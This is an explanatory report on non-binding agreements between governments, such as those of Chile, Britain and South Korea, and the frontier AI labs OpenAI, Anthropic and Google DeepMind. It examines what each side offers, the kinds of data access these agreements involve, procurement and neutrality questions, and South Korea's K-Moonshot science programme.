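# Government agreements with frontier AI labs on research, talent and responsible AI, and the data access they trade

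## What governments and AI labs agree to, and what each side holds

On 16 November 2026, in San Francisco, Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a three-page memorandum of understanding on the use of AI in Chile's public services. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the few frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are two others. Since February 2025, ministries in Britain, the United States, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, among others, have signed similar documents with one or more of the three. The lab usually offers use of its models, training, help with research and cooperation on safety. The government offers some mix of scientific data, access to the public sector and the benefit of its reputation.

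GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Chilean memorandum. It reprints a report from the Santiago newspaper El Mercurio, whose reporters saw the document. The two sides want to improve public services, teach civil servants to use AI and support startups. They will explore bringing in ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex, and products for education, health and cybersecurity. OpenAI representatives will join monthly working sessions at the ministry. Neither side commits to investment, minimum purchases or computing infrastructure in Chile, and any paid service needs a separate agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying publicly, "The MoU sets no investment or purchasing commitment."

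Chileans argued mostly about data. The memorandum has no clause on state databases and leaves the terms for data processing and information security to "future contracts". Gael Yeomans, who leads the opposition party Frente Amplio, accused the minister, Lincolao, of signing behind the country's back. Lincolao replied, in CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026), that the agreement involves no data sharing or purchase of services, and that any commercial relationship would go through a tender. He seems to be right about what the memorandum contains. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) also found no authorisation for OpenAI to access state databases. But the researcher Claudia López told Cooperativa that the danger lies in the later contracts, which could concentrate citizens' information with a single supplier. The memorandum cannot settle that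 concern because it leaves those contracts for later.

### A statement of intent

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together. It usually has no legal force, so neither party can sue if the other stops cooperating. Governments tend to state this explicitly. The Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic signed "a statement of intent" that "is not intended to have legal effect", and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding".

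A memorandum is separate from any procurement contract that may follow it. In a procurement contract, a government and a supplier agree on a product, a price and what happens if the supplier fails, normally after several suppliers have competed. Anthropic announced that the British science department had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, at first for job seekers. Anthropic described this as building on its memorandum with Britain, which did not include a commitment to give it this work. Chile also handles purchasing separately. The OECD's record of national AI policies lists a 2026 directive from the state purchasing body ChileCompra on how public bodies should buy AI projects through its marketplace.

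A research agreement is narrower and names a project, divides the work, and settles who owns the results and who may publish them. A data-sharing agreement is a separate document that sets out which data will be shared, for what purpose, who may use it and when it must be deleted. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) requires a data-sharing agreement before any personal data is processed between the parties. This rule covers only personal data, so under the memorandum measurements from a fusion experiment could be shared without such an agreement, subject to any conditions set by the data's owner.

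A memorandum can face a legal challenge at home even if it has no legal force. El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reported that the Chilean memorandum includes a confidentiality provision. Jaime Araya, a member of the lower house, asked the Contraloría, the office that checks the legality of what Chilean ministries do, whether Lincolao had the power to sign it. 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026) reported that the office wrote to the ministry on 18 November and gave it ten working days to explain. Araya also objected to the secrecy and wants stricter transparency when a public body deals directly with a multinational without a prior tender. His complaint is fair, because a tender comes with publication rules that a ministry can avoid for a while by signing a memorandum first.

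### Why neither side wants a binding text

Procurement law is probably the ministry's main reason for signing a statement of intent instead of a contract. Most governments must let suppliers compete before they buy, so a minister has no right to promise a lab a contract at a signing ceremony. Under the British memorandum with Google DeepMind, signing neither helps nor hurts the company in later competitions, and Lincolao makes the same point about tenders.

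A ministry can also sign before it knows what it wants. In Chile, a joint team still has to set goals and write a first work plan, according to Constantin. In Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain, a detailed promise about any one model would soon be obsolete, because the agreement runs for 36 months and the company will replace its models several times in that period.

The Australian Government says on a page about a later memorandum with Microsoft that it wants "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements" to set expectations, signal intent and build relationships with the industry. It hopes these arrangements will lead to investment and better safety.

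Labs give up very little. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called OpenAI's British memorandum nebulous, saying it pleases politicians who want to show that the country is competing in AI but binds nobody. Engadget also speculated about a less innocent motive, that regulators who depend on a company's tools may go easier on it. El Mercurio made a milder version of the point, calling the Chilean agreement a doorway into the state, with direct lines to public bodies, universities and startups.

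The drawback is that nobody can enforce the useful parts either. British scientists are supposed to get priority access to some of Google DeepMind's research tools, meaning they can use them earlier or on better terms than the public. If the company stopped providing this access, the government could do little more than complain or decline to renew the agreement.

### What each side has to offer

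Of what labs have to offer, governments seem to want early use of the models most. Labs can also provide engineers. Google DeepMind may lend some to British departments, and in Seoul, according to Reuters' *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (2026), the company and the government agreed on a campus where Google would work with local engineers and startups. Some labs also offer computing credits, which are prepaid use of a model. Capital Brief's *Anthropic signs MoU with federal government to collaborate on AI* reported $3 million in credits for four Australian research institutions. Anthropic announced the credits alongside its memorandum with Australia, but the memorandum does not include that sum. In Singapore, OpenAI also committed more than S$300 million, according to *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), a release from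 MDDI, the country's digital ministry.

AI labs know what their next models can do before anyone outside does, and a ministry cannot buy that knowledge on the open market. Google DeepMind has agreed to exchange information with British officials on economic effects, new security risks and signs that AI progress is speeding up.

The state holds scientific records and the administrative files from running hospitals, schools and tax offices, which no company can collect for itself. The US Department of Energy runs the country's national laboratories, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced a memorandum to "explore opportunities" for more joint work there on AI and advanced computing. A state is also a very large customer, and it trains much of the talent that labs want to hire. South Korea's memorandum with Google DeepMind explicitly covers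 talent, along with joint research and responsible use of AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'*.

Regulation matters too, even when it is routine. Data centres need land, power and permits, and Anthropic has agreed to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. The official standing a lab gains from an agreement is harder to value. A hospital or bank deciding whether to trust a lab can take a minister's signature as a sign that someone has vetted it, even if no one has.

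### Five kinds of data access

"Data access" in these agreements can mean at least five things, which differ in what is shared and who shares it with whom, though public argument often treats them as one.

- Scientific datasets, from the state to the lab. Britain and Google DeepMind will identify priorities for AI-ready datasets in fields such as fusion energy. An AI-ready dataset is data that someone has cleaned, labelled and documented so that a model can train or run on it. Choosing which datasets to prepare is a good deal less than handing them over.
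- Personal records, from the state to the lab. A hospital might pass patient files to a company that is building an alert for doctors. The GOV.UK assistant could raise the same issue in a smaller way, since it can hardly give a jobseeker tailored advice without learning something about the jobseeker.
- National-language text, from the state to the lab. A national library might let a lab train on its digitised newspapers, so that the model writes the language better. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain no such transfer, and neither does Australia's with Anthropic. The nearest thing is a plan for a version of Google's Gemini model that follows England's national curriculum, which anyone can read anyway.
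- Usage data, from the lab to the state. These are a lab's statistics on what people use its models for. Anthropic publishes some as its Economic Index, and Australia wants to draw on the index to study farming, mining, health care and finance.
- Model-testing information, from the lab to the state. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) described an agreement under which a Singaporean regulator and Microsoft will develop tests together, including tests of how safely a model behaves in different languages.

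The risks depend on the type of data. With personal records, the main concern is privacy. With scientific datasets, it is more likely to be price, because the public paid for the data and the lab may earn from it. Usage data doesn't give the lab access to citizens' records, but the lab compiles the figures and a ministry has little means of checking them.

Testing information mostly goes to AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reported that Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, in the same round of announcements as the Anthropic memorandum. The institute is to get priority technical access to Google DeepMind's frontier models. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the institute's work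 with OpenAI "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Responsible-AI clauses are passages like these, in which the parties say they will cooperate on safety, testing or good practice.

The institutes also have agreements with each other. In May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute, it arranged to share expertise with the British one on new capabilities and how to test for them, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The US and British governments plan to exchange staff between the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*. So a government might learn something about a lab's models through an ally, though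 an institute may not be free to pass on what a lab tells it in confidence.

### Agreements from February 2025 to November 2026

Each of the nine agreements in the table has an official page from the government or the lab. The table doesn't list every agreement, since El Mercurio counted ten countries besides Chile in OpenAI's programme for governments alone. Three of the pages are announcements, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*, 2026), from Google DeepMind (2026) on South Korea, and from OpenAI on Chile. The date given for OpenAI's memorandum with the UK is the day the UK government published it.

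| Date | Country and ministry | Lab | Subject | Official page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 February 2025 | United Kingdom, science department | Anthropic | Public services, science, usage data | Full text, UK government |
| 21 July 2025 (published) | United Kingdom, science department | OpenAI | AI opportunities, technical information on capabilities and risks | Full text, UK government |
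| 11 December 2025 (published) | United Kingdom, science department | Google DeepMind | Public services, science, AI security | Full text, UK government |
| 18 December 2025 (announced) | United States, Department of Energy | OpenAI | AI and advanced computing for science | Announcement, OpenAI |
| 1 April 2026 | Australia, industry and science department | Anthropic | Safety, usage data, infrastructure, skills | Full text, Australian Government |
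| 27 April 2026 | South Korea, Ministry of Science and ICT | Google DeepMind | Joint research, talent, responsible use | Announcement, Google DeepMind |
| 20 May 2026 (announced) | Singapore, digital ministry | Google | Public services, workforce, enterprise, security | Announcement, MDDI |
| 20 May 2026 | Singapore, digital ministry | OpenAI | Applied AI lab, talent, wider access | Announcement, MDDI |
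| 16 November 2026 | Chile, science ministry | OpenAI | Public services, training, startups | Announcement, OpenAI |

An announcement gives only one party's account of an agreement, so it deserves less trust than the agreement's text. In Chile's case, the newspaper report supplies some of the missing information.

### Two questions about neutrality

Critics who say a government has taken sides by signing an agreement may mean that it has favoured one company or that it has tied itself to one country, and it can do either without the other.

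Vendor neutrality is a government's freedom to buy from, regulate and work with competing AI companies on equal terms. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic rules out preferential treatment in purchasing, grants and regulation, and leaves the government free to make similar arrangements with others, as it then did with Microsoft. Chilean members of parliament wanted to know why their ministry had chosen OpenAI. A neutrality clause can keep a tender formally open, but officials who have met one company every month and trained on its tools will probably still write a specification that matches those tools.

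Strategic neutrality is a country's ability to avoid depending on, or siding with, one great power's AI companies. Singapore announced agreements with Google and OpenAI on the same day, which helps its vendor neutrality but not its strategic neutrality, since both companies are American. The US government takes an interest in whether countries choose American AI. Its Department of Commerce supports the Chilean partnership through a programme that promotes American AI exports, and OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for governments as one for countries that want to build on "democratic AI rails".

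Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a winner of Chile's national prize for applied science, asked whether the country wants to depend technologically on a company with so little ethics. California had sued OpenAI over alleged safety failures on the day of the signing. Lincolao responded to the charge of dependence by saying that the ministry is working with several partners, including the voice company ElevenLabs, to build up Chile's own abilities. Having more partners makes Chile less dependent on OpenAI, but it reduces dependence on the United States only if some of them are not American or if Chile can build enough for itself. Chile has started building its own technology with Latam-GPT, an open-source language model for the region that its national AI centre coordinates. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) described the project as a bid to rely less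 on both American and Chinese technology.

In July 2026, Kenneth Tiong, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked how the country would keep its access to frontier models after a US order barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's. The ministry's reply began by calling such access "helpful for specific use cases", including advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

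## South Korea and Google DeepMind: research, talent, safety and scientific data

South Korea's agreement with Google DeepMind is mostly about advanced research. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, signed it on 27 April 2026 with Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive. They met in the Seoul hotel where AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had beaten the Korean master Lee Sedol ten years earlier. The text of the memorandum does not appear to be public, so readers have to rely on accounts from the ministry, the company and the president's office, which don't always agree. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its own memorandum with the company in full.

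### What the two sides agreed

According to Asia Business Daily's report on the ministry's announcement, the joint research covers life sciences, weather and climate, and "AI scientists" (AI systems that do parts of a researcher's job, such as proposing a hypothesis and planning an experiment to test it). Most of the work would centre on a new state institute, the National Science AI Research Center, which was due to open in May 2026. The two sides also want to support the ministry's three research hubs for AI in biology.

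What the company brings is clearer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) lists five of its systems for science:

- AlphaEvolve, a programming agent that designs and improves algorithms. Google DeepMind points to early uses in drug discovery and energy.
- AlphaGenome, which predicts how mutations in human DNA affect what genes do.
- AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.
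- AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that helps researchers think up hypotheses and check them. The company would also advise the ministry on using it in the government's own AI Scientist Project.
- WeatherNext, a forecasting model, which could help Korea prepare for extreme weather and manage wind and solar power on the grid.

Most of this is still tentative. Google DeepMind will "begin by exploring collaborations" with Seoul National University, the science university KAIST and the three biology hubs. More than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use AlphaFold, so the memorandum can't do much to widen access to it. The ministry probably stands to gain more from AI co-scientist, because the company is offering its engineers' advice along with that tool.

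The agreement belongs to a programme that Google DeepMind calls National Partnerships for AI. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, December 2025) described the company's work with Britain as "a blueprint for other countries". The Korean agreement follows the British model on science and safety but seems to leave out public services, which take up a good part of the British text.

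South Korea and Google DeepMind will look for internships at Google DeepMind for Korean students, and their researchers will visit each other. Google DeepMind describes the "AI campus" planned for Seoul as a facility within Google's offices there. According to the ministry in Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea*, Google would completely remodel its existing startup campus of about 2,000 square metres in the Gangnam district before the end of 2026.

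It is unclear how many DeepMind researchers would work at the Korean AI campus. President Lee Jae Myung asked Hassabis to send at least ten. His policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, told reporters that Hassabis "instantly accepted our request" (Yi, 2026, *Google to open AI campus in Korea*), but said in the same briefing that Hassabis had agreed to "actively consider" it. Kim and Jin, reporting for Reuters, say only that Hassabis would consider the request. This weaker version is safer to believe. Google DeepMind's own announcement includes no number and no commitment to post anyone to Seoul.

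The ministry and the company will form a joint working group to carry out these plans, which will meet by video every quarter and in person once a year. That is few meetings for three scientific fields, a talent programme and safety research, so progress will depend on the separate projects the group manages to start.

### K-Moonshot

The research part is meant to serve K-Moonshot, a government project to speed up Korean science with AI. It is part of the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), in which the presidential AI strategy committee aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan's twelve areas of work include talent, Korean models and international initiatives.

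The science ministry set out K-Moonshot in a strategy paper dated 25 February 2026, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)*, two months before Hassabis's visit. The ministry argued that Korea has competitive AI and good researchers in fields such as biotechnology and chips, but that its research data is scarce and fragmented and its institutes and companies work separately. It also warned that large technology companies were entering science with enormous technical and financial strength, and gave Google's GraphCast weather model and AlphaFold 3 as examples. The ministry therefore treated Google as a competitor in February and signed it up as a partner in April, and both views are probably right.

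The first target is to double research productivity by 2030, which the ministry measures by Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of scientific papers. That share was 4.1% in 2023, and the target is 8.2%, which would rank Korea about fifth in the world. This is an odd measure for an AI project because the share rises only if Korea improves faster than the rest of the world, where scientists also have AlphaFold. The ministry also cites a finding that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. Some of that gap must come from differences between early adopters and other researchers, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone used AI.

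The second target is to complete twelve national missions by 2035. In February these were still candidates, chosen partly from 1,786 ideas sent in by researchers and the public.

| Field | Candidate mission | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biotechnology | Faster drug development | Ten blockbuster drugs from AI by 2035 |
| Biotechnology | Brain implants | Treatments for blindness, dementia and depression by 2035 |
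| Energy | Ships with small nuclear reactors | Full design finished and building begun by 2035 |
| Energy | Fusion | A small Korean reactor that generates electricity by 2035 |
| Energy | Solar cells | Large multi-layer cells with 35% efficiency by 2035 |
| Physical AI | Humanoid robots | Robots that live alongside people by 2035 |
| Physical AI | General robot models and computing | Use across industry and daily life by 2035 |
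| Space | Data centres in orbit | Launch and trial service by 2035 |
| Materials | Rare earths | Full replacement of heavy rare earths by 2030 |
| AI scientist | World-class AI scientist | Fully autonomous discovery by 2035 |
| Semiconductors | Low-power AI chips | A clear world lead by 2035 |
| Quantum | Error-corrected quantum computer | Solutions to hard industrial problems |

Google DeepMind's work closely matches two of these, drug development and the AI scientist. Weather and climate, the third field in the memorandum, isn't on the list, but the strategy covers it elsewhere through a planned earth science model. This is one of six foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) that the ministry wants to build, and another is for biology. The ministry intends to build them on a Korean base model, so Korea plans its own systems in the fields where Google DeepMind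 is offering AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. For the AI scientist, the ministry says it will bring in private companies' technology now while developing its own for the longer term.

Most of the strategy's practical detail is about getting data for these models. The ministry will start by collecting the best data from 23 government-funded research institutes, science universities and similar bodies, opening it to others and turning it into AI-ready datasets. The government-funded institutes alone have about 16,000 specialists and more than 60 years of records. The ministry wants to begin with data that is easy to check and reproduce, such as calculations, sensor readings and the output of automated laboratories. Large facilities such as particle accelerators would feed in their measurements automatically. Specialist centres for materials and biology would set common standards and develop tools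 to clean, label and anonymise data.

Persuading scientists to share their data may be the harder problem. A laboratory that has spent years collecting measurements gains little by giving them to rivals. The ministry is considering whether to count a published dataset as a research achievement, and whether to run a platform where institutes can trade data. It also wants more projects to write a data management plan at the start, and hopes for a research data law that members of parliament would introduce.

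### Who gives data to whom

Roy makes the strongest claim about the data exchange in *Google DeepMind joins South Korea's K-Moonshot to tackle scientific challenges with AI*, an article for the cryptocurrency site crypto.news. Roy writes that both sides have committed to "a deep exchange" of models, tools and "vast scientific datasets", but cites only "recent reports".

The ministry's version is much weaker. In Asia Business Daily's account, the two sides will "pursue cooperation" on developing and validating AI models and tools, and on the "utilization of scientific data". The account describes cooperation rather than an exchange of models, tools and datasets. Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor the report by Yonhap, the Korean news agency, which KPL published as *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026), mentions data. At the ceremony,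 Hassabis said he hoped to make scientific progress by "sharing Google's models with leading Korean research institutions", according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"*.

There is good evidence that Korea will receive Google's models, but only one vague phrase, "utilization of scientific data", suggests that Google might receive Korean data. The phrase could mean as little as Korean biologists running AlphaGenome on their own samples, or as much as Google training its next model on the records of Korean institutes. None of these accounts identifies a dataset or specifies whether data may leave the country, whether Google may train on it, when Google would have to delete it, or whether a separate data-sharing agreement has to come first.

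Under the February strategy, data could reach Google's researchers through the new national centre. The ministry wants a special rule that would let institutes take their data to the centre for use there, in consultation with the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency. The rule is meant to bring together data now held at separate institutes, not to send it abroad. But the centre is also supposed to host the joint research with Google DeepMind, so a visiting DeepMind researcher could find data from a dozen institutes in one place. The centre's rules on who may log in and what data may leave would then matter more than anything in the memorandum.

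The strategy also has a draft list of rewards for companies that join K-Moonshot: priority use of national research data, large laboratories and the state's AI chips, and a share of the intellectual property. The ministry seems to have had Korean companies in mind, since it planned to approach those building the country's own AI models, members of a Korean software association and companies working in the mission fields. DigitalToday reported that the ministry signed a K-Moonshot memorandum with a group of domestic firms. Google DeepMind now has a memorandum tied to K-Moonshot too. If it gets the same rewards, "utilization of scientific data" could include priority use of national research data. If it doesn't, Korean firms will have better access to public data than Google will.

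Three days after the signing, Bae cited the memorandum at a meeting of science ministers as an example of the international cooperation he wants more of. The ministers also discussed a new data policy aimed at getting high-quality data to the private sector, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology* (2026), which does not connect the policy to the memorandum.

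### An example: Korean genomes

Suppose the working group picked genomics. AlphaGenome takes a long stretch of DNA and predicts what it does in the body's cells, for example how active a gene will be in the liver. To judge a mutation, a researcher runs the model twice, once with the usual DNA letter and once with the changed one, and compares the results. A large difference suggests the mutation matters.

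In September 2026 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a catalogue of such predictions for about nine billion variants (Kim Mi-jung, 2026, *구글딥마인드, DNA 변이 90억개 AI로 분석…"질병 원인 신속히 찾아"*). The human genome has roughly three billion letters, each of which can change into three others, so nine billion is about the number of possible single-letter changes. Sequencing more Koreans would therefore hardly lengthen the list.

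Korean data could show where the model's predictions are wrong. If the model predicts that a certain variant halves the activity of a gene that protects the heart, a hospital with both its patients' genomes and their medical records can check whether carriers have more heart disease. If the variant is common in Korea and rare in Europe, the Western collections that most genetic research relies on may contain too few carriers to tell. Tissue samples in which a laboratory has measured gene activity directly would be even more useful, because a model can train on those measurements.

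Google DeepMind puts effort into obtaining data like this. It has joined the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, in a five-year consortium to fill gaps in existing data and build AI-ready genomic datasets for the next generation of models, as the institute describes in *Google DeepMind, Google.org and Sanger Institute to launch new AI consortium*.

A Korean project could produce a cleaned dataset, a better model, a discovery such as a new drug target, and some papers. None of the accounts of the memorandum specifies who would own them. Usually, the hospital would keep control of its records, Google would keep its model, and a contract would divide any patents. This arrangement favours Google, because the hospital can insist that Google delete the files at the end but can't easily remove what the model has learnt from them. If Korea wants something lasting in return, it has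 to ask before the data is shared, perhaps for free use of the improved model by Korean researchers or a share of the income from it.

Privacy would also slow things down. Korean law treats genetic information as sensitive, and a genome is very hard to anonymize because the sequence itself can identify its owner. The ministry hopes to ease this with better tools for removing identities and a proposed biological data law that would combine and speed up the reviews by ethics and data boards. Rainfall and radar records raise none of these problems, which may be one reason weather is on the list of joint research even though it isn't a K-Moonshot mission.

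### What the safety part adds

The ministry and Google DeepMind will jointly research safety frameworks (developers' written rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and safeguards built into models. They will also keep discussing test methods with South Korea's AI safety institute. At the signing, Bae cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how far AI had advanced in hacking, and DigitalToday quoted him as hoping for joint research "to reduce the risks when AI is used incorrectly".

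Google DeepMind presents this as following on from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Google and the Korean firms Samsung and Naver, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish a safety framework, to state in it what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are voluntary but fairly specific about what a company has to do.

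The new clause is weak by comparison. Accounts of it mention no new threshold, deadline or promise to let the Korean institute test a model before release. It adds a named partner and a regular meeting at which Korean officials can ask how Google is keeping the promises it made in Seoul. Britain got more from the company. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum with shared access to data, joint publications and named topics, such as monitoring the written reasoning of models for signs of trouble. The British institute had worked with the company for two years by then, so South Korea may get similar terms in time.

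Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, is law. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies whose AI systems took more than a set amount of computing to train must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, keep a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. They must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and large foreign providers need a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for a company of Google's size, and the ministry said it would not impose any fines for at least the first year.

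The memorandum can't loosen these duties and doesn't seem to extend them, but it could make the Act work better. A ministry that receives a risk report from Google has to judge whether the tests behind it were sound, and few people outside the labs know how to do that. The best argument for the clause is that joint research on test methods would teach the Korean institute's staff some of what they need to know.

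The science ministry enforces the Act and is also the partner that wants Google's models, engineers and campus, so it will have to decide how strictly to read risk reports from a company whose help it has asked for. Nothing suggests that the ministry has gone easy on Google. Venture Square's *Google Korea, In-depth Discussion of Core Issues of AI Basic Law* reported that a committee set up by Google Korea had held two expert forums on the law in the first half of 2025, though companies routinely discuss new laws.

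Lee and Hassabis also discussed international rules. Lee thought the existing ones were insufficient. According to Yi, Hassabis agreed and said that rivalry between the United States and China made common rules hard to reach. Yi said Hassabis also proposed that countries such as South Korea, Britain and Singapore work on safety together. The idea is attractive for a country that doesn't want to choose sides, but all three countries now have agreements with Google or Google DeepMind, so the group would start with close ties to an American company. South Korea has diversified a little by also signing with OpenAI and Anthropic and by funding Korean models.

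### Since the signing

It is unclear how much of the agreement has been carried out. The campus was due before the end of 2026, and no reliable report confirms that it has opened or that any DeepMind researchers have moved to Seoul. The national centre was due to open in May. Its director, Yoo Yong-gyun, was already in place in April and joined a discussion with Google DeepMind after the ceremony, but it is not known what the centre has done with the company since then. The working group should have held at least two of its quarterly meetings by now, but neither side seems to have published anything about them.

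On 20 May, ZDNet Korea reported that the government was discussing whether to adopt the AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve tools.

In August, Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, as Kim Mi-jung (2026) reported in *구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여*. As part of a wider shift from research to products, Google broke up the team behind its Nobel Prize-winning work and moved its members to Gemini, the company's main commercial model. John Jumper, a central figure in AlphaFold, has left. South Korea therefore signed up for scientific help from a company that now seems to give science for its own sake less priority. The scientific work has not stopped, however, as AlphaGenome Atlas came out a month after the reorganisation.

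K-Moonshot has progressed separately, and science ministers approved a roadmap for it in September. On 10 November the ministry held a seminar in Seoul on the rules and infrastructure the roadmap needs, which Song Yun-seop (2026) covered in *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…"AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원"*. Officials there promised to standardise and open up research data, much as they had in February.

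## The United Kingdom's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Unlike South Korea, Britain has published its agreements, each of which would fit on two pages. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed the first two, and his successor, Liz Kendall, signed the third.

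| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help citizens find government information and services online | Look for uses across government and business, possibly in justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, possibly lend engineers, try to build a Gemini for England's curriculum |
| Science | Explore ways to speed up research | No section of its own, only possible research facilities that use AI | Support automated laboratories, give British scientists priority access to science models |
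| Infrastructure | Explore securing the supply chain for advanced AI | Look for ways to deliver the government's plans, possibly in AI Growth Zones | Nothing on data centres |
| Safety information | Continue research with the AI Security Institute | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | Priority technical access for the institute, exchange on capabilities and risks |
| Data | British "data assets" as a strength to build on, Anthropic's usage data | No datasets | Priorities for AI-ready datasets, no personal data without a data-sharing agreement |
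| Procurement | No effect on future decisions | No effect on future decisions | No advantage or disadvantage, no intended conflict of interest |
| Duration | None given | None given | 36 months |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding, no financial commitments |

The memoranda are not legally enforceable, so their verbs are the best guide to how much each side meant to commit. The UK government's memorandum with Anthropic describes two activities as already under way: work on how citizens use government services online, and research with the AI Security Institute. The two sides only intend to explore the other subjects it lists.

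The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI covers more topics but makes fewer firm commitments. Five of its sentences list things the two sides "may" do, from work on defence and justice to skills workshops. OpenAI might also take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. One stated goal is "sovereign AI", which here means that Britain keeps driving critical research and takes an active part in developing the technology. This definition doesn't require Britain to control the models, computers or data, and an American company's research office in London would count towards the goal.

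Google DeepMind made firmer promises, but mostly where keeping them required little of it. British scientists "will receive" priority access to its science models, and the company benefits when good scientists use them. On public services, it "may" lend engineers, "will explore" the government version of Gemini and "will seek to" build the one for schools. The most tangible item is the automated laboratory. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) describes a site where robots directed by Gemini would make and test hundreds of materials a day in search of better superconductors, among other things. In March 2026, the government still expected it to open that year.

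Google DeepMind also agreed to support the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal pact between the two governments on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The pact did not exist when Anthropic and OpenAI signed their memoranda. It has since become caught up in trade disagreements, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Talks have restarted, but the governments remain stuck on Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, which Google pays. There is no sign that Google DeepMind's commitment has affected the talks. It is still odd for a research partnership, because it commits the company to back a deal in which it has money at stake.

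### Three ways of writing about data

Anthropic's memorandum has the vaguest wording. The two sides will explore how AI could advance science, building on Anthropic's capabilities and on British strengths in research and "data assets". That phrase could cover anything from satellite images to UK Biobank, a research database with the health records and genomes of half a million volunteers. The memorandum allows officials and the company to discuss such data but gives Anthropic no right to any of it. The two sides would have to work out later which data is involved, who owns it, whether a model may train on it and what Anthropic would pay. The phrase mostly serves to promote British science, but it also shows that the government counted its data among the things it had to offer.

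The OpenAI memorandum's section on technical information covers what models can do and how they might be dangerous, so the information would mainly go from the company to the state. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in September 2025 that the memorandum "does not grant access to public data", according to Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025). He was right about the text, but a lab can receive public data without a clause on datasets. If a civil servant pastes a witness statement into ChatGPT, the statement goes to OpenAI's servers, and the contract for ChatGPT determines what the company may do with it.

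Google DeepMind and the government will "identify priorities for AI-ready datasets", for instance in fusion energy. Suppose a laboratory has thirty years of sensor readings from a fusion experiment, in several formats, with paper notes on which instruments were faulty. To make the data AI-ready, someone has to put the readings on one timescale, correct for the faulty instruments and mark each moment when the hot gas became unstable. A model could then learn to predict the instability. This work is slow and expensive, so some datasets have to come first, and the memorandum gives Google DeepMind a say in which ones. That benefits the company even if the finished datasets are open to everyone, because few others have the staff and computers to make as much use of them. The memorandum leaves open who would pay for the preparation, who could use the results and whether Google could train commercial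 models on them.

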